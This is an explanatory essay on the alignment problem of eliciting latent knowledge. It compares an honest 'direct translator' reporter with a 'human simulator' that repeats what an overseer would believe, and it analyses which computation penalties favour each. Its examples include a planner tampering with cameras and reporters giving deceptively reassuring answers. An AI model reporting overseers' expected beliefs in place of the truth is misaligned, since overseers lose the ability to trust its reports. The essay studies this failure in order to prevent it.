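# The computational cost of simulating an overseer and of translating a predictor's internal state

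## The predictor, the reporter and two ways to fit the training answers

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A trained model's internal state can hold information about the world that its ordinary outputs leave out, and the problem is to train the model to give that information when asked plain questions. The problem took its present form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

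A model can give the right answers in training in two ways. It can translate the predictor's internal state into ordinary language, or it can work out what the person who wrote the training answers would say. The two methods give different answers only where that person would be wrong, which is where an honest answer is most valuable. They also take different amounts of computation, so developers could penalize the model for computation during training. The penalty helps if translating takes less computation than simulating the person, and does harm if it takes more.

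### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy example in which an AI runs the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with more sensors and actuators than a person could operate. The AI's core component is a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast camera footage from the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. Another model, trained on human ratings, scores each forecast. A planner searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast scores best.

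This works because people can judge footage even when they cannot follow the actions behind it, but relying on footage is also why it fails. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it while the camera goes on showing a diamond, because there is a fake on the pedestal or a screen in front of the lens. Both kinds can score equally well, since the planner scores only the footage. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the planner would then be searching for ways around all of them, and Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on the cameras staying ahead of that search.

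If the diamond has been stolen and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show one because of a screen, part of its computation has to represent the screen. This is what people mean when they say the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their informal criteria is that a feature of the computation tracks the fact robustly and lowers the predictor's loss by doing so.

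They therefore add a *reporter*, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An *overseer*, who is a person with or without AI help, provides the training labels by looking at each scene and writing down the answer. Overseers can label only scenes they understand, so the training set has to consist of easy ones. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and occasionally try to tamper with the camera in ways that anyone could spot. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy scenes will also answer honestly about scenes that would fool the overseer.

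### Two nets and two reporters

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter learns, which depends on what there is to read inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for concreteness, that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Running the net forwards is easy, because you just start at the top and draw a value for each variable in turn. Running it backwards, from an observation to its likely causes, is called inference. This can be very hard, because the number of possible combinations of causes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

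An example with three variables and made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose the diamond is in the room with probability 0.9 and, independently, someone has tampered with the camera with probability 0.01. The footage shows a diamond if either is true, which has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901. A viewer who sees a diamond should therefore believe it is there with probability 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9%. Now suppose there is also an arrow from the SmartVault's actions to the tampering variable, and the SmartVault takes an action that makes tampering certain. The footage is no longer evidence, because it shows a diamond whether or not one is there. The probability that the diamond is there drops back to 0.9, and much lower if the action also lets a thief in.

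In this picture, the overseer also reasons with a Bayes net, which may lack that arrow. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor, may well have found the arrow because including it improves forecasts. The variables can differ too. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the overseer has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

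When the SmartVault stops a robber and the camera correctly shows the diamond still in place, the predictor infers that a diamond is at the pedestal's coordinates. A *direct translator* is a reporter that maps the predictor's internal variables onto the overseer's concepts. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, it loops over the coordinates, finds the diamond, sets the overseer's variable to "inside the SmartVault", and answers yes. A *human simulator* takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage from the predictor. It runs the overseer's inference on them in a copy of the overseer's net, and also answers yes.

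In the tampered scene, the SmartVault's actions corrupt the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics that the overseer doesn't know about. A thief takes the diamond, but the footage looks the same as before. The direct translator loops over the coordinates, finds the diamond in the thief's pack, and answers no. The human simulator runs the overseer's inference on footage of a diamond and actions that look harmless. It confidently answers yes because the overseer's net has no arrow from those actions to tampering.

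| | Honest scene | Tampered scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast footage | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal |
| Predictor's internal state | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond in robber's pack, camera corrupted |
| Direct translator's answer | Yes | No |
| Human simulator's answer | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern of answers appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions. It also gives an example in which the two reporters' answers suddenly diverge. A robber makes ten attempts, each time putting up a screen that displays a film of the untouched room. The first attempt takes one second and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth falls between two camera frames. Both reporters say that the diamond has gone in attempts one to nine, where the overseer can see the screen go up. On the tenth,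 the direct translator's answer barely changes, because the event has barely changed, but the human simulator now says that the diamond is still there, because the overseer can't see the screen go up.

A human simulator can be sophisticated. If the overseer has AI assistants, the simulator can work out what the assisted overseer would conclude, and Christiano and colleagues still call it a human simulator. It can also avoid the overseer's lapses of attention by doing best-effort inference, which means filling in the overseer's variables from the observations as well as its computation allows. But it never uses the part of the predictor's state that has no counterpart in the overseer's understanding.

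### Equal loss, and label errors

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its answer loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. If the overseer has labelled every training scene correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on all of them and so have the same loss. Adding more scenes of this kind would not separate them by loss. The two reporters disagree only on scenes that would fool the overseer, which the overseer cannot label correctly.

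Systematic label errors break the tie in favor of the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Suppose the overseer mislabels k scenes out of n, and each answer that differs from the label adds one to the total loss. The direct translator gives the true answer on those k scenes, so its average loss is k/n. A simulator that reproduces the overseer's mistakes has a loss of zero. The errors have to be systematic because random slips follow no pattern that a simulator could reproduce. People make plenty of systematic errors, and an overseer who falls for a certain kind of trick will tend to fall for it each time.

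There is some experimental evidence that trained models pick up such errors. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on political articles written with a deliberate progressive or conservative slant. An automated grader rated 82.0% of the original model's answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after fine-tuning. The figure was 64.8% when they stated the evaluator's slant in each training prompt and asked for an unbiased answer at test time. The experiment did not involve a reporter reading a predictor's state, and every training example was slanted, whereas a careful overseer would make few mistakes. Harris and colleagues also cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors and copied others.

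Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside. I think their reason is good only if there is a way to favour the translator over the overseer simulator when both fit the training answers equally well.

 

Several methods could reduce the error rate. The overseer can decline to label doubtful scenes, and an AI critic can point out how a confident answer might be wrong. The loss can penalise only answers that are unambiguously worse than some alternative. Developers can also look for the few examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour and relabel or discard them. Christiano and colleagues mention that an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with enough care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had discussed much the same problem earlier, puts more weight on label errors. They read him as expecting trouble with sufficiently powerful models because the best predictor of the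 labels will always model the person who gives them.

### The penalty that decides between them

Even flawless labels leave a tie, so something other than the answers has to settle it. Christiano and colleagues add a regularizer, a penalty on some property of the reporter itself, such as its complexity or the computation it uses. Training then minimizes

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters have zero answer loss, only the penalty differs, and whichever reporter has the lower penalty has the lower total. The size of λ does not affect the order. (All this assumes that training finds the reporter with the lowest total, which gradient descent does not guarantee.)

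With label errors, λ does matter. Write P(T) for the direct translator's penalty and P(S) for that of a simulator that copies every error. The translator's total is k/n + λP(T), the simulator's is λP(S), and the translator wins when

k/n < λ × (P(S) − P(T)).

Christiano and colleagues call the right-hand side a margin of error. With λ at 0.1, the value in their pseudocode, and a penalty gap of 0.01, training favors the translator at any error rate below one in a thousand. If the gap is negative, because translation has the larger penalty, no error rate is low enough. They therefore discuss the penalty before the data. Developers can't simply raise λ to widen the margin, because at some point a reporter that guesses with little computation will score better than both of the others.

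### What a solution has to achieve

ARC holds proposals to an unusually strict standard. It treats the work as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. The breaker chooses how the predictor works inside and how the overseer reasons. The builder may reply that the scenario contradicts itself or is implausible. If neither objection holds, ARC rejects the strategy, however well it might do in other scenarios. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* describes the aim as finding competitive algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to serious deception.

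The breaker must describe a case in which the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a straightforward question, even though the predictor's state contains the right answer. Disputes over whether a diamond with half its atoms replaced is still the same diamond do not count.

The Bayes net is a move in this game. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor could reason like one at least some of the time, though they do not believe that a trained network is a single tidy net. They also argue that it would be odd for a good method to fail on such a simple case. They suspect that the messiness of real networks affects the size at which a method fails more than whether it fails. In an example they call a caricature, a method that fails beyond 10^9 parameters on a clean net might work up to 10^12 on a messy one.

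The standard is this strict because a method that works on today's systems might stop working, with little warning, soon after AI surpasses people in important domains. But a counterexample shows that a method could fail without showing how likely that is, so finding out whether a computation penalty would work on a particular system requires evidence about that system.

Solutions must also be competitive with what Christiano and colleagues call the "unaligned benchmark", the ordinary system that developers would otherwise build. The honest system must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it a question. Ideally, the extra computation it needs grows more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs. If the honest system weren't competitive, developers who cared more about performance than honesty would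 have a strong reason to build the ordinary one.

The requirement rules out some attractive ideas. One is to train AI assistants to do science and teach the overseer everything the predictor's state reflects, so that the overseer would notice any tampering. But learning to explain something may take far more computation than learning to predict it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. If the same is true of the SmartVault, the assistants would exceed the computation budget before they had taught the overseer everything.

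## What counts as the cost of a reporter

Christiano and colleagues describe three ways to penalize a reporter: by the length of its description, by the computation time it spends on an answer, or by that time plus the predictor's work that the answer relies on. These penalties can rank the same two reporters differently. A lookup table with a billion entries is very long but takes almost no time to use, whereas a program that searches for the factors of a large number fits on a page but might run for years.

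The penalties are defined for a predictor that is a variational autoencoder, which makes its forecast in two stages. It first uses the earlier footage and the proposed actions to sample z, a list of numbers that represents what is going on in the scene. It then generates the later footage from z. The reporter, R, computes an answer from a question and z, using its weights, θ.

| Charge | What the reporter receives | Penalty |
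| --- | --- | --- |
| Description length | question, z | ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights |
| Own time | question, z | running time of R(question, z; θ) |
| Total time | question, ε, earlier footage, actions | running time of R(question, ε, earlier footage, actions; θ) |

Under the total-time charge, the reporter gets ε, the random numbers the predictor used to draw z, instead of z itself. It then has to rebuild whatever parts of z it needs, and the charge includes the time this takes.

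### Description length

A human simulator has to contain the overseer's whole model of the world, a method of inference, and a way to extract the observations from z. A direct translator only has to define each of the overseer's concepts in terms of z. It can leave out how those concepts relate to one another, so you might expect it to be shorter.

Narrowing the questions should widen the gap between the computational costs of a translator and a simulator. If the only question is where the diamond is, a translator needs just the definitions of a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the entire model to answer well. A reporter that can answer only one question could still be useful, because developers could train a general reporter to match its answers.

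The sum of squared weights is only a rough stand-in for description length. Christiano and colleagues say that it is probably not the most realistic choice and that using it would require care about the network's architecture. For example, in many networks you can double the weights in one layer and halve them in the next without changing any answers, but the sum of squares will change. Stopping training early is another way to favor simple reporters. Christiano and colleagues don't spend long choosing between these methods because they think the same counterexample defeats all of them.

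The counterexample is a predictor with a very big net. The simulator's length depends on the overseer's net, which stays the same size, while the translator's length can grow with the predictor's net. To answer how many people are in a room, for example, the translator needs to define a person in the predictor's terms. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the definition has to be in terms of rigid bodies. It may get longer with each step from there to molecules, atoms and fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the definition can't keep getting longer forever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and the overseer's could have the same effect.

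They work out a more precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The predictor models every cell. The overseer sees only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explains these counts by supposing there are objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally and one of size 13 that moves along a row or column. To report whether an object is at some location, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, while the simulator needs only its size, how it behaves and what produces it.

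Now suppose that the objects consist of more and more cells. The translator's list of patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a description of how the objects behave grows more slowly. At some size the translator becomes the longer of the two. The rules of the game don't get any longer, so even a predictor that has a short description might need a long translator. (A good predictor also has to describe the likely starting positions, which may not be short.)

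There is a limit to what description length can do for translation. Write H for the length of the simulator, which is roughly the length of the overseer's model, and D for the length of the translator. Then

saving from translation = H − D ≤ H,

because D can't be negative. The translator might be able to borrow some of the predictor's machinery, which would make D smaller, but the saving would still be at most H, and H stays the same however large the predictor gets. D has no such limit. Even if the translator is only a thousandth as long as the predictor, a long enough predictor will make it longer than H.

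Christiano and colleagues try to get around this by giving the translator credit for what it reveals about the predictor. A translator might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish if those variables meant something else. It therefore works with few predictors, and knowing the translator tells you a lot about the predictor. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. So the penalty adds up the lengths of the reporter and the predictor, and subtracts the length of the simplest predictor that the reporter would also work with. (The full formula also counts how badly the reporter's answers fit each predictor's forecasts.)

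This fails if the simulator does a spot check. Before answering each question, it compares a randomly chosen detail of the predictor with a stored description, and outputs nonsense if they don't match. It then works with only one predictor, so it gets as much credit as the translator. Storing the description adds little if the description is short, as it would be if the predictor were a simulation built on a few physical laws.

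### Computation time

The own-time charge is based on how long the reporter takes to answer. It has an effect only if the reporter's weights control that time. A network that always runs the same number of layers takes the same time whatever it has learned, so the reporter has to be able to stop early or skip work. Developers would calculate the time from the architecture and the input instead of measuring it with a clock, because gradient descent needs a differentiable penalty. Another option is to limit the reporter's computation.

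A reporter's computation is counted separately for each question. A translator may be able to look up one fact quickly, but a simulator has to do inference in the overseer's whole net to answer even a simple question.

According to Christiano, the saving in description length is at most a constant, the complexity of the overseer's model, but the saving in time can be as large as all the computation used for inference in that model, which grows as computers get bigger.

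A simulator can have a short description and still need a lot of computation. Suppose the overseer's net has 100 yes-or-no variables, and at most three arrows point to each. Three parents can take eight combinations of values, so at most 800 probabilities describe the whole net. But inference by going through every combination of the 100 variables would involve 2^100 cases, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A simulator with less computation than that has to approximate, and more computation may let it approximate better, while its description can stay at 800 numbers.

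This is only an upper limit on the saving. The translator saves far less if the simulator can answer the training questions with little inference, and nothing if translation itself takes too long. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set the terms of its contest, asked entrants to assume that the simulator can easily do inference good enough to match the translator's answers and that translation can take arbitrarily much computation. It allowed that someone might still think of a trick for generating hard questions, but made no such exception for its assumptions about complexity.

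### Charging for the predictor's work

The total-time charge is based on the order in which the predictor computes things. The forecast footage comes last, because the predictor has no reason to compute anything after it. A reporter that is supposed to tell you about the diamond is suspicious if it depends on this final output. The variables that represent the diamond come earlier, or "upstream", because the predictor needed them to work out what the camera would show.

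Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read, and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is like attaching a question-answering model to every layer of a network and preferring the ones attached to earlier layers. That penalty alone would favor a reporter that reads only the predictor's inputs, which take no computation to produce, and redoes all the predictor's work itself, so the penalty must also include the reporter's own computation.

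In the pseudocode, the predictor draws the entries of z one at a time, each from a distribution that depends on the entries before it, using one random number per entry. Those random numbers make up ε. A reporter that has ε and the inputs can recompute an early entry quickly, but it has to compute the intermediate results before it can get a late one. The reporter's running time therefore includes any of the predictor's work that it relies on, so the developers need to measure only that running time.

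(The pseudocode is a sketch. One line still hands z to the reporter, though the rest of the code replaces it with ε. Also, in training the distribution of z depends on the later footage, which the reporter doesn't receive, so it couldn't rebuild z exactly. Both look like slips that wouldn't affect the argument.)

This seems to help translation. Suppose, for example, that a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips on camera long after the robber has gone. The overseer sees the rip and correctly labels the diamond as stolen. Both reporters give this answer, so the choice between them depends on the penalty.

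Suppose the scene lasts ten minutes and the predictor works through it in order, using one unit of computation per minute. (These numbers are made up.) The theft happens in minute 2 and the screen rips in minute 9. The translator can stop as soon as the predictor's computation reaches the theft, so it needs two units. The simulator has to determine whether the overseer will find out, so it needs at least nine units, plus the computation for inference in the overseer's net.

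### The robber who tampers first

However, the overseer's belief can sometimes be predicted before the truth can. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens. The robber is competent enough to leave no clue, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the robber tampers with the camera, it's already clear that the overseer won't believe the diamond was stolen, but still unclear whether it will be.

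Suppose the tampering happens in minute 1 and the robber takes the diamond in minute 6.

| | Screen that later rips | Camera tampering before the theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the diamond's fate becomes clear | Minute 2 | Minute 6 |
| When the overseer's belief becomes clear | Minute 9 | Minute 1 |

A reporter that works from the overseer's belief can answer "the diamond is safe" after one minute. That answer is wrong, and the reporter was supposed to catch this kind of case.

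Making scenes like the ripping screen more common in training would not necessarily lead the total-time charge to choose the translator, because a reporter doesn't have to stick to one method. When the predictor is very large and each further step takes a lot of computation, the reporter does better to work through the predictor's computation gradually. It should stop when the expected improvement from going on is worth less than the expected computational cost.

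An honest reporter would look for an argument that the diamond will really be there, and say yes once it found one. A faster reporter would say yes once it found an argument that *either* the diamond will be there *or* the overseer will believe it is. Write t(truth) for the cost of computing far enough to settle whether the diamond is there, and t(belief) for the cost of settling that the overseer will believe it is. Ignoring the cost of the search for arguments,

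honest reporter's cost = t(truth),

faster reporter's cost = the smaller of t(truth) and t(belief).

The faster reporter never uses more computation, and it makes no mistakes in training because the overseer's beliefs about the training scenes are correct. So if t(belief) is smaller in even one training scene, the faster reporter uses less computation on average and has the same answer loss. For example, a robber might tamper with the camera but then leave without taking the diamond. The overseer correctly labels the diamond as safe, and the faster reporter can give that answer without working out what the robber will do.

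The search takes some computation, but not much compared with running a huge predictor. The reporter could use a coarse simulation that is less accurate than the predictor but sometimes gives a confident answer. If finishing the predictor's computation would take a million units of compute and the search takes a thousand, the search is worthwhile as long as it succeeds more than one time in a thousand.

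Christiano and colleagues note that the reporter can save still more computation by answering yes as soon as it finds that the overseer is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone. The overseer labels only scenes that seem clear, so training penalizes a yes only when the overseer would confidently say no.

The SmartVault's own actions, rather than a robber's, could tamper with the camera in this way, perhaps because no other kind of tampering would lead the reporter to answer that the diamond is safe. A planner that searches for well-rated outcomes would then tend to select this kind of tampering, so it could occur more often in deployment than it would by accident.

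Several contest entries tried other ways of limiting what the reporter reads. Some penalized the number of variables it depends on. Others trained another model to reconstruct the footage from those variables and penalized the reporter if that model succeeded. The Alignment Research Center found almost the same counterexample to any version in which the reporter chooses what to read, because in some scenes the reporter needs fewer variables to work out what the overseer will believe than to work out what is true.

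Other entries did not let the reporter choose which variables to read. One approach gives it a small, fixed set of variables for each question. But the predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, and where it stores a given fact might depend on the order in which it inferred other facts. In that case, no fixed set would be enough. Another approach trains many reporters on random subsets of the variables, in the hope that some subset is enough for translation but not for simulation. But if simulators need far fewer variables than translators, almost any subset that is enough for a translator will also be enough for a simulator.

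The total-time penalty fails only partly. The faster reporter still looks for arguments about whether the diamond is really there, so it has to contain something like a direct translator, mixed with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that developers could separate the two and keep the translator. They think it is plausible, but less than 50% likely, that with better penalties, bad reporters would typically have this structure. In practice, they would include the total-time penalty among several others, train a different reporter with each combination of penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter described tampering.

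### Own time per question

Own time is the most useful of the three measures for comparing translation with simulation. Description length can give a translator only a fixed advantage, which disappears if the predictor is complex enough. Total time depends on whether the truth or the overseer's belief becomes clear first, which has little to do with how hard it is to translate the predictor's concepts. Own time avoids both problems, but it has another if translation takes more computation as the predictor grows.

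Leaving the computation of z out of the reporter's cost also fits the requirement that an honest system be competitive. The predictor has to compute z to make its forecast, whether or not anyone asks a question, so honesty adds only the reporter's own computation at run time. By reading z, a translator can use the results of the predictor's inference without repeating it.

From here on, the *speed penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows with the reporter's computation time on each question. The *translation cost* is the computation a direct translator does on one question, beyond what the predictor has already done. The *simulation cost* is the least computation with which a human simulator can match the overseer's answers on the training questions. It is defined as a minimum because the speed penalty also favors simulators that use less computation, including ones that skip any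 inference the training questions don't require.

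## A fixed overseer and a growing predictor

With a small predictor, translation should take less computation than simulation. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could reverse as the predictor grows. Their argument has three premises:

1. The simulation cost depends on the overseer's model and on the work of extracting the observations from the predictor's state. Neither has to change when the predictor gets bigger.
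2. The translation cost grows with the predictor and has no obvious upper limit.
3. When two reporters have the same answer loss, a speed penalty gives the lower total loss to the one that uses less computation.

If all three hold, then past some size of predictor the simulator is cheaper and the speed penalty selects it.

Growth alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because the translator's computation could keep growing but level off below the amount needed to simulate the overseer. Christiano and colleagues say only that the translator's computation may grow with "no obvious upper limit", which is a weaker claim than "no upper limit". That possibility is enough for a counterexample, but it isn't a forecast about real networks.

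The assumption that simulating the overseer takes a fixed amount of computation is also an idealization. A simulator that does the best inference it can might keep improving with more computation, so the amount it uses might not be constant. The simulator might also need less computation of its own, because a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them needs a good model of how people think, and the simulator could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because preventing the reuse wouldn't stop a simulator from modeling the overseer by itself.

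### Where the two costs meet

A small model shows what the argument implies about size. Let n be the number of operations the predictor uses for one forecast, and suppose that

translation cost = a × n^b,

simulation cost = H,

where a, b and H are positive constants. (H is now a number of operations, not a length.) The exponent b sets how fast translation gets more expensive. With b = 1, doubling the predictor doubles the translation cost. With b = 0.5, the predictor has to become four times as big to double it. The *crossover point* is the size at which the costs are equal:

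n = (H/a)^(1/b).

With the made-up values a = 0.001, b = 1 and H = 10^12 operations, the crossover is at 10^12/0.001 = 10^15 operations.

| Predictor's operations | Translation cost | Simulation cost | Cheaper reporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^12 | 10^9 | 10^12 | Translator, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^11 | 10^12 | Translator, by a factor of 10 |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^12 | Neither |
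| 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^12 | Simulator, by a factor of 10 |
| 10^18 | 10^15 | 10^12 | Simulator, by a factor of 1,000 |

Developers who tried the speed penalty on a predictor of 10^12 operations would see it work by a wide margin, but the same penalty would favor the simulator if the predictor were 10,000 times larger.

In every row, translation takes only a thousandth of the predictor's own computation. The honest system would therefore use 0.1% more computation per question than the ordinary one, and would easily be competitive at run time. The speed penalty still favors the simulator, because it depends on how the translator's computation compares with the simulator's, not with the predictor's.

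Label errors could reverse the choice before the crossover. The error rate that training can tolerate is proportional to the computation that translation saves, H − a × n^b. In the illustration, translation saves 90% of H at 10^14 operations, half at 5 × 10^14, and nothing at 10^15. An error rate that is harmless with a small predictor could therefore be too high for a larger one still below the crossover.

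The crossover is very sensitive to b. With the same a and H but b = 0.5, it moves to 10^30 operations, and a machine doing 10^21 operations a second would need about 30 years for one forecast of that size. With b = 2, it falls to about 3 × 10^7 operations. So even someone sure that the crossover would eventually happen would know very little about when, unless they could also estimate how fast the computation needed for translation grows.

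A simulator that needs little computation also leads to other bad reporters. For example, a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers, to pick one of the worlds that the overseer would think possible given the footage. Its answers then change with the predictor's state without describing what is in it. When judging its contest, the Alignment Research Center noted that this method is simpler and faster than translating whenever the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. It gave the best of the entries that failed in this way an honorable mention, since it had already listed the low-computation simulator as a counterexample.

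### A predictor with 10^13 nodes

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a predictor whose net has 10^13 nodes, or variables, to illustrate how the computation needed for translation grows. To answer almost any question, the translator might have to process many of these nodes, which can take a lot of computation even if each step takes little.

A predictor that has a variable for every point in space could easily reach this size. If you divide a room ten meters on each side into 10^13 cubes, each cube is a little under half a millimeter across. A translator that checks every cube for the diamond, at ten operations per cube, uses 10^14 operations, a hundred times as many as the simulation takes in the illustration above.

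Narrower questions take less work. To find out whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the translator might search only a region 20 centimeters on each side. This contains 80 million cubes, so the search takes 8 × 10^8 operations. But halving the width of the cubes multiplies both figures by eight, even though the question is the same and so is the overseer's idea of a diamond. (The translator can skip the loop entirely if the predictor already keeps a variable for the diamond's position.)

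The node-counting argument works if the penalty measures total operations, or elapsed time on a machine with a limited number of processors. The steps of the loop don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough processors could do them all at once and then combine the results in pairs, which takes 44 rounds for 10^13 nodes. Doubling the number of nodes adds only one round, so a penalty on elapsed time would barely rise as the predictor grew, whereas a penalty on total operations would rise in proportion to the number of nodes.

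### The Game of Life

The SmartVault story is too vague about the predictor's variables to determine how the required computation grows. Christiano and colleagues also admit that they have no general way to specify a correct translation. The correct translation is clear in their Game of Life example, which they use to compare both computation and description length. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano, uses a similar example. The Alignment Research Center later returned to the game in work that tries to identify gliders, small moving patterns, by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output.

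Under the rules, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor uses these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observations so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. To make a forecast, it draws one of the remaining histories and counts the live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block.

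The overseer explains these counts with seven kinds of object:

| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, in 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, in 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active regions, in 3% of steps |
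| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active regions, in 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active regions, in 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active regions, in 0.1% of steps |

Active and Stable are catch-all categories for counts that confuse the overseer. D is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The overseer doesn't know the pattern, only that something of size five is moving. That is enough for it to predict that a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

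The overseer's inference works like the predictor's, but with histories of objects instead of histories of cells. The overseer discards every history that would have produced different counts and rescales the rest. (The pseudocode for this step starts from the predictor's probabilities instead of the overseer's, which must be a slip.)

Every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. Put simply, the direct translator runs this program:

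```
pattern = the cells that make up the object
answer = 0
for each history of cells the predictor still thinks possible:
    if the pattern is at that place and time:
        answer += probability of the history
```

The human simulator runs this one:

```
answer = 0
for each history of cells the predictor still thinks possible:
    counts = live cells in each block
    beliefs = the overseer's inference from counts
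    answer += probability of the history
              × belief that the object is at that place and time
```

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a scene where the two approaches give different answers. Thick walls of stable cells protect a glider, and the overseer believes the glider is safe as long as the walls are intact. An adversary turns part of a wall into active cells that keep the count in every block at the value the overseer expects. The adversary can then get through and change the glider's path. An honest reporter would answer that part of the wall is active, but a human simulator would answer that it is stable because the counts haven't changed.

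The translator's program above can't handle this scene because it looks for a fixed pattern of cells, and active regions don't have one. The translator would need a different test, such as whether the cells keep changing from step to step.

### What the example assumes

Both programs go through every history that the predictor has not ruled out, so they differ only in the work they do for each history. The translator checks for a pattern of cells, while the simulator extracts the counts and runs the overseer's inference on them. Nobody could run either program in full, because even one block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2^1,000,000 possible starting positions. A practical reporter would use a few sampled histories.

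Suppose that each object consists of k cells, and let k increase. The translator has to compare all k cells to confirm a match, so its work grows in proportion to k. Christiano and colleagues assume that the overseer's observations get coarser as the objects get bigger, so that the simulator's work grows more slowly than k. If so, the translator uses more computation than the simulator once the objects are large enough.

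| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Finding the pattern for an object takes little computation | Assumed |
| Finding an object in a history of objects takes little computation | Assumed |
| Extracting the counts from a history of cells takes little computation | Assumed |
| Observations get coarser as objects get bigger | Assumed |
| The overseer's inference grows more slowly than k | Assumed, on the strength of the coarser observations |
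| An exact match takes k comparisons | Derived from what a match is |
| For large enough k, translation costs more | Derived from the other steps |

The simulator's advantage depends mostly on the assumption about coarser observations. Suppose an object is 1,000 cells wide and fills one block, and then grows to 10,000 cells wide. If the blocks stay the same size, the object fills 100 of them. The overseer then has 100 times as many counts to explain, and the translator has 100 times as many cells to compare, so the simulator may gain no advantage. If the blocks also become ten times wider, the object still fills one block and the simulator's work stays the same. Widening the blocks seems a reasonable way to model people, whose eyes take in the same amount of detail however finely a predictor divides up the world.

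It is less obvious that extracting the counts takes little computation. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, the overseer sees a grid 10^10 cells wide as 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, each 10^7 cells wide. Counting the live cells in a single frame means reading 10^20 cells. Comparing every cell of an object that fills one block means reading only 10^14, a million times fewer. So the simulator can be the reporter that needs less computation only if the predictor has already computed the counts and the simulator can read them. The predictor has to compute them to make its forecast, but in the pseudocode the simulator computes them again from the history of cells.

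The crossover could also require a very large k because the overseer's inference, as written, goes through every possible history of objects. A single frame with 100 places, each empty or containing one of the seven kinds of object, has 8^100 possible arrangements, or about 2 × 10^90. This number doesn't depend on k, so translation still takes more computation than simulation when k is large enough, but k might have to be around 10^90. For the crossover to happen at a realistic size, the simulator needs a much faster way to infer objects from counts, which it may have if the training questions don't require hard inference.

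The translator can also save work by stopping at the first cell that doesn't match, or by checking only a random sample of cells. If at least a tenth of the cells differ from the pattern, 100 random checks will miss every difference at most about once in 38,000 attempts, however large the pattern is. But a sample would probably miss a single wrong cell, which can change everything the pattern does next. A translator might therefore avoid the linear cost if it can tolerate near misses, but not if it needs exact matches.

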